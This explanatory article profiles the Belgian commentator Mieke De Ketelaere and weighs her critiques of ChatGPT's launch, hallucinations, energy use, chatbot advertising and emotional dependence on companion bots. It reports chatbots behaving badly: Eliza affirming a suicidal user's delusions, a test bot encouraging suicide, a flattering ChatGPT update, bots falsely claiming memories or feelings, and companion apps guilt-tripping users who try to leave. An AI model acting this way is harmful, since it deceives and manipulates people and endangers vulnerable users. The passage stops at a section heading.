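# Mieke De Ketelaere on ChatGPT, AI hype and emotional attachment to chatbots

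## Who is Mieke De Ketelaere, and how did she become a commentator on ChatGPT?

Geertrui Mieke De Ketelaere is a Belgian engineer, author and adjunct professor at Vlerick Business School who has commented on ChatGPT in the Belgian media since January 2023. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. De Ketelaere talks about the hype around such systems, their human-like manner, their mistakes and the attachment some users form to them. She came to the subject after some 25 years of data and analytics work for multinational companies, and she still advises companies on artificial intelligence (AI).

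De Ketelaere qualified as an industrial engineer in Ghent in 1992 and two years later took a master's degree in engineering cybernetics, the science of control systems, in Stuttgart. She writes on her website that her thesis there was about predicting energy consumption with neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain. She then began a doctorate in Auckland on AI in healthcare, where she built a system to indicate when to induce labour. By her account, the doctors refused to use it because it didn't factor in their wish to plan births within working hours, and she gave up the doctorate because she would not adapt it.

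Vlerick Business School's staff profile, *Mieke De Ketelaere*, lists Microsoft, IBM, SAP and SAS among her later employers. She worked at Microsoft from 2003 to 2007 and then at SAS, which makes analytics software, until 2019. At SAS she worked in customer intelligence, the use of data to predict what customers will do. In *Eureka! with Mieke De Ketelaere* (2021), an interview on the website of the analytics agency MultiMinds, she recalled how awkward it was to spend her days looking for new ways to "get into customers' heads" and her evenings on stage urging restraint with personal data. She was still enthusiastic in that interview about marketing departments that turn customer data into profit.

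In May 2019 she moved to IMEC, a Belgian research centre for chips and digital technology, to lead its AI programmes. She stayed until 2023, part-time for the last two years. Vlerick appointed her in 2021, and she teaches sustainable, ethical and trustworthy AI there. Mathieu Michel, then Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation, also picked her for his advisory group on digital policy, the Digital Minds, whose 22 members came from companies and research institutions. Some of her speaker biographies, such as the one from the agency A-Speakers, date that appointment to 2020, but the group first met in June 2021.

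### *Mens versus machine* and the AI translator

De Ketelaere wrote her first book, *Mens versus machine* ("Human versus machine"), during the 2020 lockdown. The Flemish publisher Pelckmans released it that November, and French, English and German editions followed. She told MultiMinds that she wanted to overcome a "complexity bias". The field had grown so fast, she said, that nobody had taken the time to explain it to outsiders, so many people thought AI was too complex to bother with, while others expected far too much of it. She believes everyone needs at least a basic idea of how AI works, because society cannot otherwise decide together what to allow.

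The book divides AI into four building blocks: algorithms, data, hardware and the people who use it. Two employees of VLAIO, the Flemish government's agency for innovation and enterprise, discussed the book in the agency's 2022 *Podcast Mens versus machine*. One of them, the business adviser Célina Buyle, said she had heard that De Ketelaere first proposed a book about how plants communicate through scent, but that the publisher advised her to begin with her own field. Buyle also called the title misleading, because De Ketelaere argues for people and machines working together.

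Her main practical proposal is the AI translator, her term for a person who gets engineers, lawyers and managers to understand one another about AI. Buyle, a sympathetic reader who recognised her own training in the role, described this person as a generalist who cannot do every specialist's work but can talk to all of them. One of the book's examples shows why such a person is needed. Amazon experimented with a system to help it select job applicants and trained it on the CVs of people it had hired before. For programming jobs these were mostly men, and the system marked women down. A programmer who checks only how well the system predicts past decisions may find nothing wrong with it. Somebody who also knows where the data came from and how the company will use the result has a better chance of seeing the problem.

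De Ketelaere told MultiMinds that such translators should also explain AI to "the broader population", and she more or less took on that role herself when ChatGPT appeared. Her book *Mens versus machine* was mostly about AI that doesn't hold conversations. The publisher's blurb gives personalised supermarket flyers, Spotify's song suggestions and self-regulating traffic lights as examples of AI in daily life.

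### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, but we can treat tokens as whole words here for simplicity. The model uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible word is to come next. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text.

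Suppose a user types "I'm back". The probabilities in this example are invented. For the first word of the reply, the model gives "Welcome" a probability of 0.60, "Hello" 0.25, "I" 0.05 and all other words together 0.10. The program draws "Welcome". For the next word, "back" has a probability of 0.90, and the program draws it. After an exclamation mark, the model predicts a marker that ends the reply, and the user sees "Welcome back!" Because the program draws words at random instead of always taking the most likely one, the same message can get a different reply the next time.

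To give the bot a personality, a developer places an instruction in front of the user's message, usually where the user cannot see it. It might read: "You are Nora, a loving and slightly jealous friend." The model is exactly the same as before, but it now calculates its probabilities from the instruction and the message together. The sentence "I missed you" shows the effect, again with invented numbers:

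| Next word | Probability without the instruction | Probability with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| missed | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| you | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All three in a row | about 0.005 | about 0.30 |

The last row is the product of the three above it. One line of instruction made a declaration of affection 63 times as likely, though no one had been waiting for the user or missing them.

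De Ketelaere gave a similar explanation in her first long interview about a chatbot, with Pierre-François Lovens of the newspaper La Libre Belgique. An English version, *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023), is on her website. She said developers on the platform she had looked at could use keywords to make a bot jealous, naive, controlling, depressed or loving. They could also import extracts from conversations between real people to strengthen the impression that the bot was human. She called this "a different world from ChatGPT". The two may well have differed in how closely they were supervised, but OpenAI also steers ChatGPT with instructions, and users can add their own.

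For the chatbots of 2026, developers follow the first round of training with more training on people's ratings of the model's answers, which makes it more helpful and polite. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, using the same word-by-word procedure. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the program feeds the earlier text back to the model at each turn, and some products add stored notes about the user. Nothing in the basic procedure checks whether a likely sentence is true, so a model can present a false statement as fact, which is called a hallucination. Many chatbots now search the web and add what they find to the text, which makes hallucinations less common but does not eliminate them.

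In Pondering AI's *Challenging AI with Geertrui Mieke de Ketelaere*, a podcast episode recorded after a Belgian trade magazine had named her IT Person of the Year 2024, De Ketelaere says AI systems are "based on advanced statistics". This is a fair description of the mechanism, though it leaves out how much such a system can do. She speaks less precisely when she describes helpfulness and harmfulness as two variables that engineers slide up and down. Developers do weigh the two against each other in training, but what a finished model has learned about both is spread over billions of numbers, not stored in two adjustable settings.

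### Companions and human-like machines

A companion chatbot is one that its maker presents as a friend, partner or confidant rather than as a tool for tasks. The Rathenau Instituut, the Dutch institute for research on technology and society, begins the summary of *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel* (2026) ("How many pixels is a hug") with chatbots of this sort, which pose as a friend or simulate a loved one who has died. De Ketelaere uses the term more widely. On Pondering AI, she counts "the simple ChatGPT" among the companions once people start to confide in it. This wider use fails to distinguish what a company designed from how people came to use it, though the two raise different questions about responsibility.

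Some people see ChatGPT as a loyal friend or even as their therapist. In University of Amsterdam's *Your best friend ChatGPT* (2025), the communication scientist Margot van der Goot says it appeals to lonely people because it is always friendly, available and affirming. The general term is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, memory or intentions to something that is not human. It is much older than ChatGPT. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh told the Flemish newspaper De Morgen (2018) that people are social beings who tend to start a relationship with any machine that looks even slightly human. Technical knowledge does not always prevent this. De Ketelaere says on the podcast that she began talking to her Google Assistant while writing her book at night, because nobody else was around and it talked back.

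### From explainer to campaigner

De Ketelaere spoke regularly about AI before ChatGPT existed. On 14 November 2022, sixteen days before OpenAI released it, she gave a keynote lecture at a European Parliament workshop on public perceptions of AI, which European Science-Media Hub's *Scientist* announced under the title "Demystifying artificial intelligence". The Dutch language magazine Onze Taal recalled in *Overstelpen computers ons straks met onzin?* ("Will computers soon swamp us with nonsense?") that by mid-January the press was carrying alarmed reports about pupils who let the chatbot do their homework. That month, De Ketelaere appeared on Terzake, the current affairs programme of the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, to explain what ChatGPT might change.

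Soon after the broadcast, De Ketelaere heard from the family of a Belgian man who had died by suicide after talking for six weeks with Eliza, a companion chatbot. They did not want to speak publicly and asked her to make the case known. She put them in contact with La Libre Belgique, which published their account on 28 March 2023 together with Lovens's interview with her. The next day, around fifty academics published an open letter, with De Ketelaere and Coeckelbergh among its five lead authors. From then on she was a campaigner as well as an explainer, and with three other experts she founded the Safe AI Companion Collective, an unpaid initiative on the risks of companion chatbots.

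Her main appearances since January 2023 are these:

| Date | Outlet | Language | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Terzake (VRT television) | Dutch | The possible impact of ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | La Libre Belgique | French | The Eliza case; the open letter |
| May 2024 | De Tijd, a business daily | Dutch | Interview about her career and views |
| January 2025 | La Libre Belgique | French | The Chinese language model DeepSeek |
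| March 2025 | Les Lundis IA (RTBF, online) | French | Ethical and responsible AI |
| May 2025 | De Matrix, a column in De Tijd | Dutch | Advertising in chatbots |
| June 2025 | VRT Radio 1 | Dutch | The energy that a ChatGPT question uses |
| March 2026 | La Libre Belgique | French | Chatbots and the people they have harmed |
| May 2026 | Trends Talk, a business programme | Dutch | Mistakes companies make when they adopt AI |
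| September 2026 | VRT Radio 1 | Dutch | A Canadian lawsuit against OpenAI; chatbots that imitate a dead parent or a former partner |

De Ketelaere wrote or co-wrote only the open letter and De Matrix, which she shares with other writers, among the items here. In the others, a journalist chose the questions and often the headline.

### Her interests

De Ketelaere earns money from the subject she comments on. She is a self-employed adviser and keynote speaker, and her website advertises keynotes and workshops. Organisers can book her in four languages, according to Read My Lips' *Geertrui Mieke De Ketelaere*, and A-Speakers invites them to ask for her fee. Vlerick Business School lists her as a senior adviser to several companies and a member of the advisory boards of GLOWI, the construction company Dethier and the digital agency Springbok. She joined Springbok's board in February 2023, between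 the Terzake broadcast and the La Libre interview. Lovens told his readers that she was a director of several digital technology and AI companies. Her 2026 book on dependence, *The Chatbot Trap*, is on sale in Dutch, French and English.

These interests do not all favour the same message. Alarm about chatbots helps to sell a book about their dangers, while her advisory work depends on companies that want to use AI. In March 2025 she led a masterclass in Ghent for executives with the technology entrepreneur Peter Hinssen. *5 hard truths about implementing AI into your business* (2025), a report by the organiser, nexxworks, warns that businesses must adapt or risk falling behind. This is the organiser's wording and not a quotation from her, but the market for AI advice depends on this sort of urgency.

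Kimberly Nevala, the host of Pondering AI, introduces De Ketelaere as a "self-professed tech optimist" who nevertheless worries about how companies are deploying AI. Nevala works for SAS, De Ketelaere's former employer, and their conversation is friendly. De Ketelaere does not object to the label. She says she studied AI because it promised to take uncertainty out of people's lives, and that for a long time it did, by forecasting illness, energy demand and fraud. She turned from engineering to advocacy when she concluded that AI was adding more uncertainty than it removed. She also says she uses ChatGPT every day.

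## What does she object to in the way ChatGPT was launched and promoted?

De Ketelaere objects to the way companies released chatbots, the human manner they gave them, how little they explained and the energy the systems use. More recently, she has written about advertising in chatbots. She does not object to ChatGPT itself, and told Lovens in March 2023 that it could be a very interesting tool for certain tasks.

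### A product without trials

De Ketelaere told Lovens that in any other field, somebody tests a product before it goes on sale. She gave the example of medicine, where a manufacturer must first check a new treatment for side effects. "With ChatGPT and chatbots, it's the exact opposite," she said. She blamed a race for artificial general intelligence, which she defined as AI that can learn an intellectual task the way a human does. On Pondering AI, she added cars and food to the comparison and complained that the companies were racing without having defined the goal.

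Lovens (2023), in *S'approprier l'intelligence artificielle et l'encadrer*, an editorial published the same day, reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. Pattie Maes, a Belgian AI researcher at MIT, shared De Ketelaere's wish for more caution and wanted development to slow down so that people had time to think.

OpenAI did some testing. It trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers and presented the November 2022 release as a research preview that would help it find weaknesses. For GPT-4, a stronger model released in March 2023, it asked more than fifty outside experts to try to provoke dangerous or false answers. These tests covered what the model would write. In a drug trial, researchers randomly give a treatment to some volunteers and not to others, then compare how the two groups are doing weeks or months later. OpenAI published nothing of that kind before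 it released ChatGPT. De Ketelaere spoke of effects on users, so this is the testing she found missing.

A chatbot is harder to test than a drug, though. A drug has a stated purpose and a dose, whereas people ask ChatGPT about recipes, code and divorce. OpenAI also changes the model every few months, so a two-year trial would describe a product that no longer existed. Her premise is also too broad, because nobody ran trials on search engines or social networks before launching them, although the record of social networks may be a reason to run such trials. But medicines agencies keep monitoring drugs after approving them. If advance testing can't catch everything, a company has all the more reason to study its users after launch.

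An episode in April 2025 supports her. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company later admitted that some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. It had no specific test for flattery, and it had released the update because its other measurements looked good.

Developers now do much more before a release. For example, they measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and they publish results. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The assessors can publish their findings, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. This oversight is still weaker than that of a medicines agency, which can keep a product off the market.

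De Ketelaere's account of how OpenAI grew less careful is partly wrong. She says on Pondering AI that GPT-2 was open, that OpenAI closed off GPT-3 after seeing deepfakes, and that investors and competition then led it to throw version 3.5 "wide open". But OpenAI held back the full GPT-2, which only wrote text, for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. She is right that OpenAI later widened access. Developers at first had to apply to use GPT-3, and in November 2022 anyone who made an account could use ChatGPT. The model stayed on OpenAI's servers, so people could use it but not copy it.

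### "A chatbot does not remember"

Eliza, the companion chatbot in the Belgian suicide case, told its user that it remembered an earlier discussion. De Ketelaere told Lovens that this was a lie: "A chatbot does not remember." She said such a bot might also claim to be tired or to have had a busy day in order to appear human. Her claim about memory is true of some parts of the product but not others.

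If a user tells a chatbot on Monday that her sister Anna is getting married, the conversation does not change the model itself. The chatbot can still answer a question about Anna ten minutes later because the text it receives includes the earlier messages. That text has a maximum length, so in a very long conversation many programs drop or shorten the oldest part, which may remove the mention of Anna. If the user starts a new conversation on Friday, a simple chatbot receives none of Monday's messages. But if she asks "Do you remember my sister?", it may well reply "Of course I do!", because that is what people tend to say.

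OpenAI began adding memory to ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to past conversations in general in April 2025. The program can now save a note such as "sister Anna, wedding in June", or look up the old conversation, and insert what it finds ahead of Friday's question. The model itself retains no more than it did before, but the product can answer correctly about Anna by using the stored record.

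Her sentence was therefore fair for a simple chatbot in early 2023 but would mislead ChatGPT users in 2026. On Pondering AI she also lists going back to a memory from eight years ago among the parts of human conversation that AI will probably never match. A program that keeps old conversations can at least retrieve the facts. Her objection still holds in a narrower form, because a bot's claim to remember is false when it has no record, and no memory function will ever give a program a busy day. "Lie" is a strong word for the output of a model that is continuing a text. It fits better when a company writes such lines into a character, or leaves them in because they keep people talking.

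Her explanation of the chatbot's human touches was less convincing. She took exclamation marks and phrases like "Oh, God no…" as signs that somebody was having fun with the user through the chatbot. She then discovered that the platform's rules did not allow developers to type live replies. The human conversations that developers imported may have contributed, but a model trained on enormous amounts of human writing can produce such touches without them.

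### Unknown data and confident mistakes

De Ketelaere called Eliza's platform a black box because outsiders knew nothing about its training data. She told Lovens that she trusted ChatGPT a little more because OpenAI and Microsoft "cannot afford to do everything and anything". But Eliza ran on GPT-J, and the research group that trained GPT-J, EleutherAI, had disclosed more about its training data than OpenAI had. EleutherAI had published and described the collection of texts it used, while OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released two weeks before the interview, gave no details of the data. She was right, though, that outsiders could not see what Eliza's makers had added to GPT-J.

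OpenAI publishes documents about its models' risks and limits, usually called model cards or system cards. De Ketelaere says on Pondering AI that when she asks an audience who has used ChatGPT, almost every hand goes up, but nobody has read the card. She suspects companies of listing everything that could go wrong so that they can point to the card later. She would prefer something like the leaflet in a box of medicine, which explains what to watch for and leaves out the chemistry. Technical cards are still useful to researchers who want to check or compare models, and a company could easily publish both a card and a leaflet.

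Such a leaflet would have to start with the fact that the answers are, in her words, "not always right". In *ChatGPT and the concept of 'truth'* (2023), Peter Van Roy, a computer scientist at the Université catholique de Louvain, gave the explanation of hallucinations that was standard at the time. He wrote that a language model contains no notion of truth and would have to build a model of the world during its training to acquire one, and he did not expect the problem to be easy to fix.

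Three years later there is still no complete fix, but products differ widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers falsely, out of all those it either answers falsely or declines to answer. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If that model had answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would have given false answers to about 24 of the other 40 and declined to answer about 16. Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, had found 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A rate of 4% would mean one or two false answers out of those 40. This gap suggests that guessing depends a good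 deal on how a company trains its model, and not only on the word-by-word procedure all the models share.

De Ketelaere's warning that these tools need an explanation is still a good one, because chatbots can also get everyday questions wrong. Before the American midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) that 14% of October's answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

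### The energy behind a question

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the average ChatGPT question uses about 0.34 watt-hours, which an oven would use in a little over one second (quoted in Willison, 2025). De Ketelaere questioned this figure on VRT Radio 1 in June 2025, pointing to the rapid growth in use and the energy needed for training.

The following month, OpenAI told the news site Axios that users were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, those prompts use 850 megawatt-hours a day, or about 310 gigawatt-hours a year. That is as much as nearly 90,000 households use if each consumes 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, and about 0.4% of Belgium's electricity consumption. The total is substantial for one product but hardly threatens the grid by itself.

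The figure is plausible for a short question. According to ZME Science, the research group Epoch AI separately estimated about 0.3 watt-hours, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Xataka On's *Sam Altman Claims ChatGPT’s Water and Energy Consumption Is Negligible* gives an older estimate of 2.9 watt-hours. Long inputs use far more energy, almost 40 watt-hours for a text of some 200 pages in Epoch's estimate. If one question in a hundred came with such a text and the rest used 0.3 watt-hours, the average would more than double to 0.7.

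So it matters what Altman meant by "average", which he did not explain. *How Much Energy Does AI Use?* (Taft, 2025) reported experts' complaints that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether he had included image generation, cooling or training. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the figure also predates GPT-5.

Willison summarised figures that the French company Mistral published for one of its own models. Training the model and running it for 18 months caused emissions equivalent to 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a single answer of about a page caused 1.14 grams. The larger figure equals the emissions from about 18 billion answers, which ChatGPT would produce in about a week. If OpenAI's ratio of training to answer emissions were similar, training would add little to each question. It may not be, since OpenAI trains larger models and runs many experiments that never become products.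 De Ketelaere was right to ask for the training figure, but she had not shown that it was large.

Some critics have exaggerated far more than she has. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, examined a LinkedIn post that equated asking ChatGPT ten questions a day for a year with a flight from New York to Paris. By Mistral's figure, those 3,650 answers would produce about four kilograms of carbon dioxide, while one passenger's share of the flight is several hundred kilograms.

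Altman has since conceded part of her argument. According to Business Today (2026), he said in February 2026 that it was fair to worry about AI's total energy consumption, but not its consumption per query. Fortune reported that he also argued that it takes a lot of energy to "train" a human, and that AI has probably caught up with humans in the energy needed to answer a question, once training is excluded. This comparison doesn't help much, because people need the energy they get from food whether or not someone asks ChatGPT instead.

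De Ketelaere's own interest is in making the systems more efficient. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it said it had developed with around 2,000 Nvidia chips. Hussein (2025), in *DeepSeek breakthrough raises AI energy questions*, called this a fraction of the computing power generally thought necessary. La Libre Belgique interviewed De Ketelaere that week and quoted her in the headline as saying that China was smarter because it understood that there are more than fifty ways to develop less energy-hungry AI. She describes several on Pondering AI, such as starting from a model that is already trained, or pruning a network, which means removing the parts that contribute almost nothing to its accuracy. She says such techniques can easily save 40% to 50%.

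She adds that big companies don't promote these methods because they don't make their profit from efficiency. But they pay for the electricity and the chips, and estimates have fallen from 2.9 to 0.3 watt-hours, which does not suggest neglect, even if better estimating explains part of the fall. Pajot (2025), in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the French think tank IFRI, was also less enthusiastic about the Chinese achievement, calling it a significant optimisation of existing technology and noting doubts about the company's figures. He agreed, though, that it called into question a business model based only on ever more computing power. Efficiency also does not guarantee lower total consumption. Table.Media's *DeepSeek* (2025) reported a warning from the International Energy Agency that greater efficiency could increase demand. If each question takes half the energy and people ask three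 times as many, consumption rises by 50%.

### Advertising

De Ketelaere wrote about advertising in chatbots in De Tijd on 23 May 2025. The headline translates as "There is no manual yet for unavoidable chatbot advertising", though an editor may have written it. On Pondering AI, she says that the user of a free product is a "data source", not a customer, and that people take to free chatbots as they take to free alcohol. She believes companies are moving from an economy of clicks and likes to an "intimacy economy" of personal conversations.

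OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. It promised to label them and to keep advertisers from influencing the answers. Advertising also pays for access for people who cannot afford a subscription. On the podcast, De Ketelaere suggests making everyone pay, which would shut some of them out. Still, people tell a chatbot things they would never type into a search engine, so even a clearly labelled advertisement is more sensitive in a chatbot.

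### Who made the hype?

De Ketelaere mostly blames engineers and investors for the rush. Jascha Bareis, of the University of Fribourg, spreads the responsibility more widely in *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕* (2026), a study of six chatbots' websites, statements by prominent tech figures and articles in The New York Times from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis describes hype as a social dynamic in which people stage and circulate an exaggerated and implausible promise for opportunistic reasons. Executives need journalists and users to pass the promise on, and Bareis calls the audience "a complicit collaborator".

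The study identifies four building blocks: companies present language models as if they were sources of knowledge, people panic about the uncanny things chatbots write, the tech giants' rivalry becomes a spectacle, and prominent figures talk of an apocalypse or an almost religious calling. De Ketelaere's complaint that nobody explained the mistakes closely matches the first. She treats the rivalry as the reason for careless releases, while Bareis is interested in it as a show that attracts attention, though it can be both.

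She has contributed a little to the excitement herself. She told Lovens that "we are in the dark web", though people could reach Eliza through an ordinary mobile app. The abstract of her June 2023 talk, in SAI's *insights Data & Ai* (2023), included a promise of applications "that were once unimaginable" and a hope of avoiding "another AI winter", a period in which disappointed funders lose interest in the field.

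Bareis goes further than De Ketelaere by claiming that the people who drive hype do not care whether what they say is true. Public statements are weak evidence for that, since they don't show what the speaker believed. And some predictions that sounded implausible in 2023 have come true.

### What capable models change

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. De Ketelaere says on Pondering AI that AI cannot reach human intelligence, partly because nobody can define it. One theorem does not refute her, but it shows that calling these systems "advanced statistics" does not mean they can never discover anything.

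Of her objections, the one about reliability depended most on the weakness of early models, and it now needs more careful wording. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line and throw away failed attempts, but someone who asks a chatbot where to vote usually doesn't know the answer and may not check it. Because of this difference, the company behind this proof can also sell a model that guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly.

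Her other objections still apply when the models improve. A better model makes a more convincing friend and probably a better salesman, and people find more uses for it, which uses more energy. The comparison with medicines also becomes stronger, because regulators are stricter about powerful drugs than about vitamin pills. De Ketelaere called ChatGPT and its rivals "overpowered" in March 2023, when they could do very little of what their successors can do now.

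## Why does she say chatbots make people dependent, and how strong is her evidence?

De Ketelaere says that people become attached to chatbots because the programs are always available, agree with them and claim to have feelings, and because the companies behind them profit from long conversations. Attachment turns into emotional dependence when a user finds the chatbot hard to give up and it harms other parts of the user's life. Her evidence is the Eliza case and the conversations and data that a handful of users later shared with her. Other research supports much of her account of how attachment forms, but it doesn't show that chatbots make the average user dependent.

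### The Eliza case

La Libre Belgique called the man Pierre and his widow Claire, to protect their young children. Pierre was a healthcare researcher in his thirties. About two years before the newspaper told his story, he began to worry intensely about climate change and withdrew from his family. He then talked for six weeks with Eliza, a chatbot on an app made by the American company Chai Research. Its replies went along with his fears and delusions. He died by suicide, and Claire is convinced that he would still be alive without those conversations.

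De Ketelaere sat in on the newspaper's interview with Claire and her parents. She told Lovens that she then joined the online discussions of the platform's developers, who seemed to be there to have fun. One called himself "Pervert Bully". She took the platform's personality keywords and imported human dialogue as signs that chatbots of this kind manipulate their users. But a model can sound human without such keywords or imported dialogue, and a developer's nickname doesn't show who set up Eliza or why.

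*Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (15 April 2023), from her own group, SAICC, undermines her phrase "the dark web", because it refers to guides on Reddit, a YouTube video and code on GitHub, all open to anyone. The complaint also describes the bot's settings as only a starting point, from which it adapts as it talks to the user. This explains Eliza's behaviour better than a malicious developer does. A language model calculates each reply from the conversation so far, so several pages of despair make a despairing reply more likely. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 17,000 conversations in which companion chatbots mirrored and amplified users' emotions.

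De Ketelaere also objected that the chatbot continued as if nothing had happened after suicide came up. She said it should have ended the conversation immediately or warned Pierre. Ending a conversation abruptly could leave a distressed person more alone, so a helpline referral seems better, but she was right that Chai needed some safeguard. Journalists at the Flemish newspaper De Standaard tested the app by creating a bot and posing as a depressed person. The bot sent a few cheering messages but later encouraged suicide, and the app never referred them to help. Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai, replied that the bots were meant as friends. A few days later he sent the newspaper a screenshot of a warning that users would now see.

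The problem persisted into 2025. In October that year, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, required Chai and three other companies to explain how they had protected children between July and September. eSafety's 2026 *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages. When Chai flagged a message as inappropriate, it switched to a model trained to tell the user so, which amounts to a reprimand for someone in distress. Chai has since told the regulator that it redirects some harmful messages in real time, and that it stopped offering free access in Australia in March 2026.

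### The dispute over the cause

Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the public broadcaster VRT, explained soon after the story broke why his newsroom had been cautious. VRT and the magazine Knack had known about the case for weeks. VRT had asked the family's intermediary, an AI expert, whether Pierre had psychological problems before he found Eliza, might have been psychotic, or took medication that affected his behaviour. The intermediary called these questions intrusive and sensational, and said the goal mattered more than the individual case. Verheyden does not name the intermediary. De Ketelaere had acted as the family's intermediary with La Libre.

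A family has a right to keep a medical history private, but outsiders can't judge how much the chatbot contributed without it. Verheyden wrote that the published excerpt showed at most that Eliza did not stop Pierre, and that a direct link remained hard to prove. De Standaard reported that Pierre had a history of psychological difficulties. His fear about the climate also came before the chatbot, so his growing reliance on Eliza may have been partly a symptom of his illness. De Standaard's test shows what the product could do in March 2023 with a personality the journalists had written themselves. It can't show what would have happened to Pierre without the chatbot.

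An earlier vulnerability does not absolve the company, though, because a bot that agrees with whatever the user says is most dangerous to someone with delusions, and a company that sells artificial friends should expect some lonely and ill customers. De Ketelaere's group, SAICC, made a fairly careful claim in its consumer complaint, writing that the conversations "contributed to a suicide". Claire's stronger claim, that her husband would have lived without the chatbot, may be true, but the published evidence cannot establish it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless cites a Euronews article about the case in the same bibliography as randomised trials, which are much better evidence of cause.

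### How attachment forms

The nexxworks website's announcement of De Ketelaere's chatbot keynote describes systems "designed to always listen, always agree, and never contradict". A friend who gets a message at three in the morning may be asleep or may answer that the sender is being unfair, while a chatbot replies within seconds and is more likely to take the sender's side. Part of this tendency to agree comes from training on people's ratings. If raters give slightly higher marks to answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, even though no engineer asked for it.

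"Never contradict" is too strong, since chatbots do correct their users. They can also be clumsy. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational harm in AI companionship, complained that the bot had responded to news of a wife's affair by asking for a name. Still, the study found that emotional reliance often grew as she describes, with people sharing a problem, receiving support and coming back for more. This reliance came with negative emotions almost as often as with dependency. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else, which suggests that the loneliness came before the reliance.

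*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, found that companion chatbots frequently expressed needs of their own, which made users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. Another participant told a companion about being tired of studying and ended up having to comfort it. When another woman's parents objected to her going to a concert, the bot suggested that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. The bot may have been right, but a chatbot that sides with a user against the people around her can make those people seem less necessary.

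In *Companionship without privacy*, an analysis on its website, SAICC argues that companion companies mainly make money by keeping users engaged through emotional intimacy. Chai's researchers supplied direct evidence for this in March 2023, the month the Eliza story appeared. They published a paper about a second model that scored possible replies by how likely they were to keep the user talking, so that the app could discard the low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method made the average conversation up to 70% longer. The scoring model will favour needy replies if they keep people talking, even if no one instructs the bot to seem needy.

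Some apps also make it harder for users to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation. The bots made users feel guilty, hinted that users would miss something by leaving, or described physically holding them back. These tactics significantly increased engagement. The sixth app did not use them, so they are a choice rather than an unavoidable property of language models.

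Not all of this clearly applies to ChatGPT. With a fixed monthly subscription, a user who talks all night costs OpenAI more than one who asks two questions, although heavy users may be more likely to keep paying. Advertising strengthens the incentive to keep people talking. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, notes that ad personalisation is on by default for the American users in OpenAI's test, and that it draws on past chats when memory is also on. De Ketelaere is right that people use general chatbots as companions. In a 2026 survey of Australian children aged 10 to 17, eSafety found that only 8% had ever used a companion app, but 54% of those who had used any companion or assistant had done so for companion-type purposes, a broad category that includes asking for advice about physical health.

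### Bots that imitate the dead

On 29 September 2026, De Ketelaere spoke on the VRT radio programme *De wereld van Sofie* about chatbots that imitate a dead parent or a former partner. She described the techniques such bots use to keep people engaged. A developer can build one by giving a language model the person's old messages and telling it to answer in the same style. The user has already been attached to that person for many years before the first conversation, whereas Eliza's users started with no attachment.

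In *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, Hulick (2026) reports a small study suggesting that bots imitating the dead can comfort people even when the bots get facts wrong, and that emotional fit may matter more than accuracy. De Ketelaere could cite the same finding as a warning, since a company would need only a few of the right phrases to hold a mourner's attention. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process*, an interviewee points out that people have always held imaginary conversations with those they miss. A bot makes this habit more literal, but it can also give a company a financial reason to prolong the conversation.

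We can't tell from comfort in the first weeks whether mourners will find it harder to let go a year later. The bot can also disappear, which may cause a second loss. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* describes a study of people who used an AI companion called Soulmate before its developer closed the service. Most of them described the closure as a death, and some tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. A bot that imitates a former partner raises another problem, because that person is alive and may not want to be copied. In public dialogues organised by the Rathenau Instituut, many Dutch people feared that AI would seem to offer social contact while weakening it without people noticing.

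### What she found in users' data

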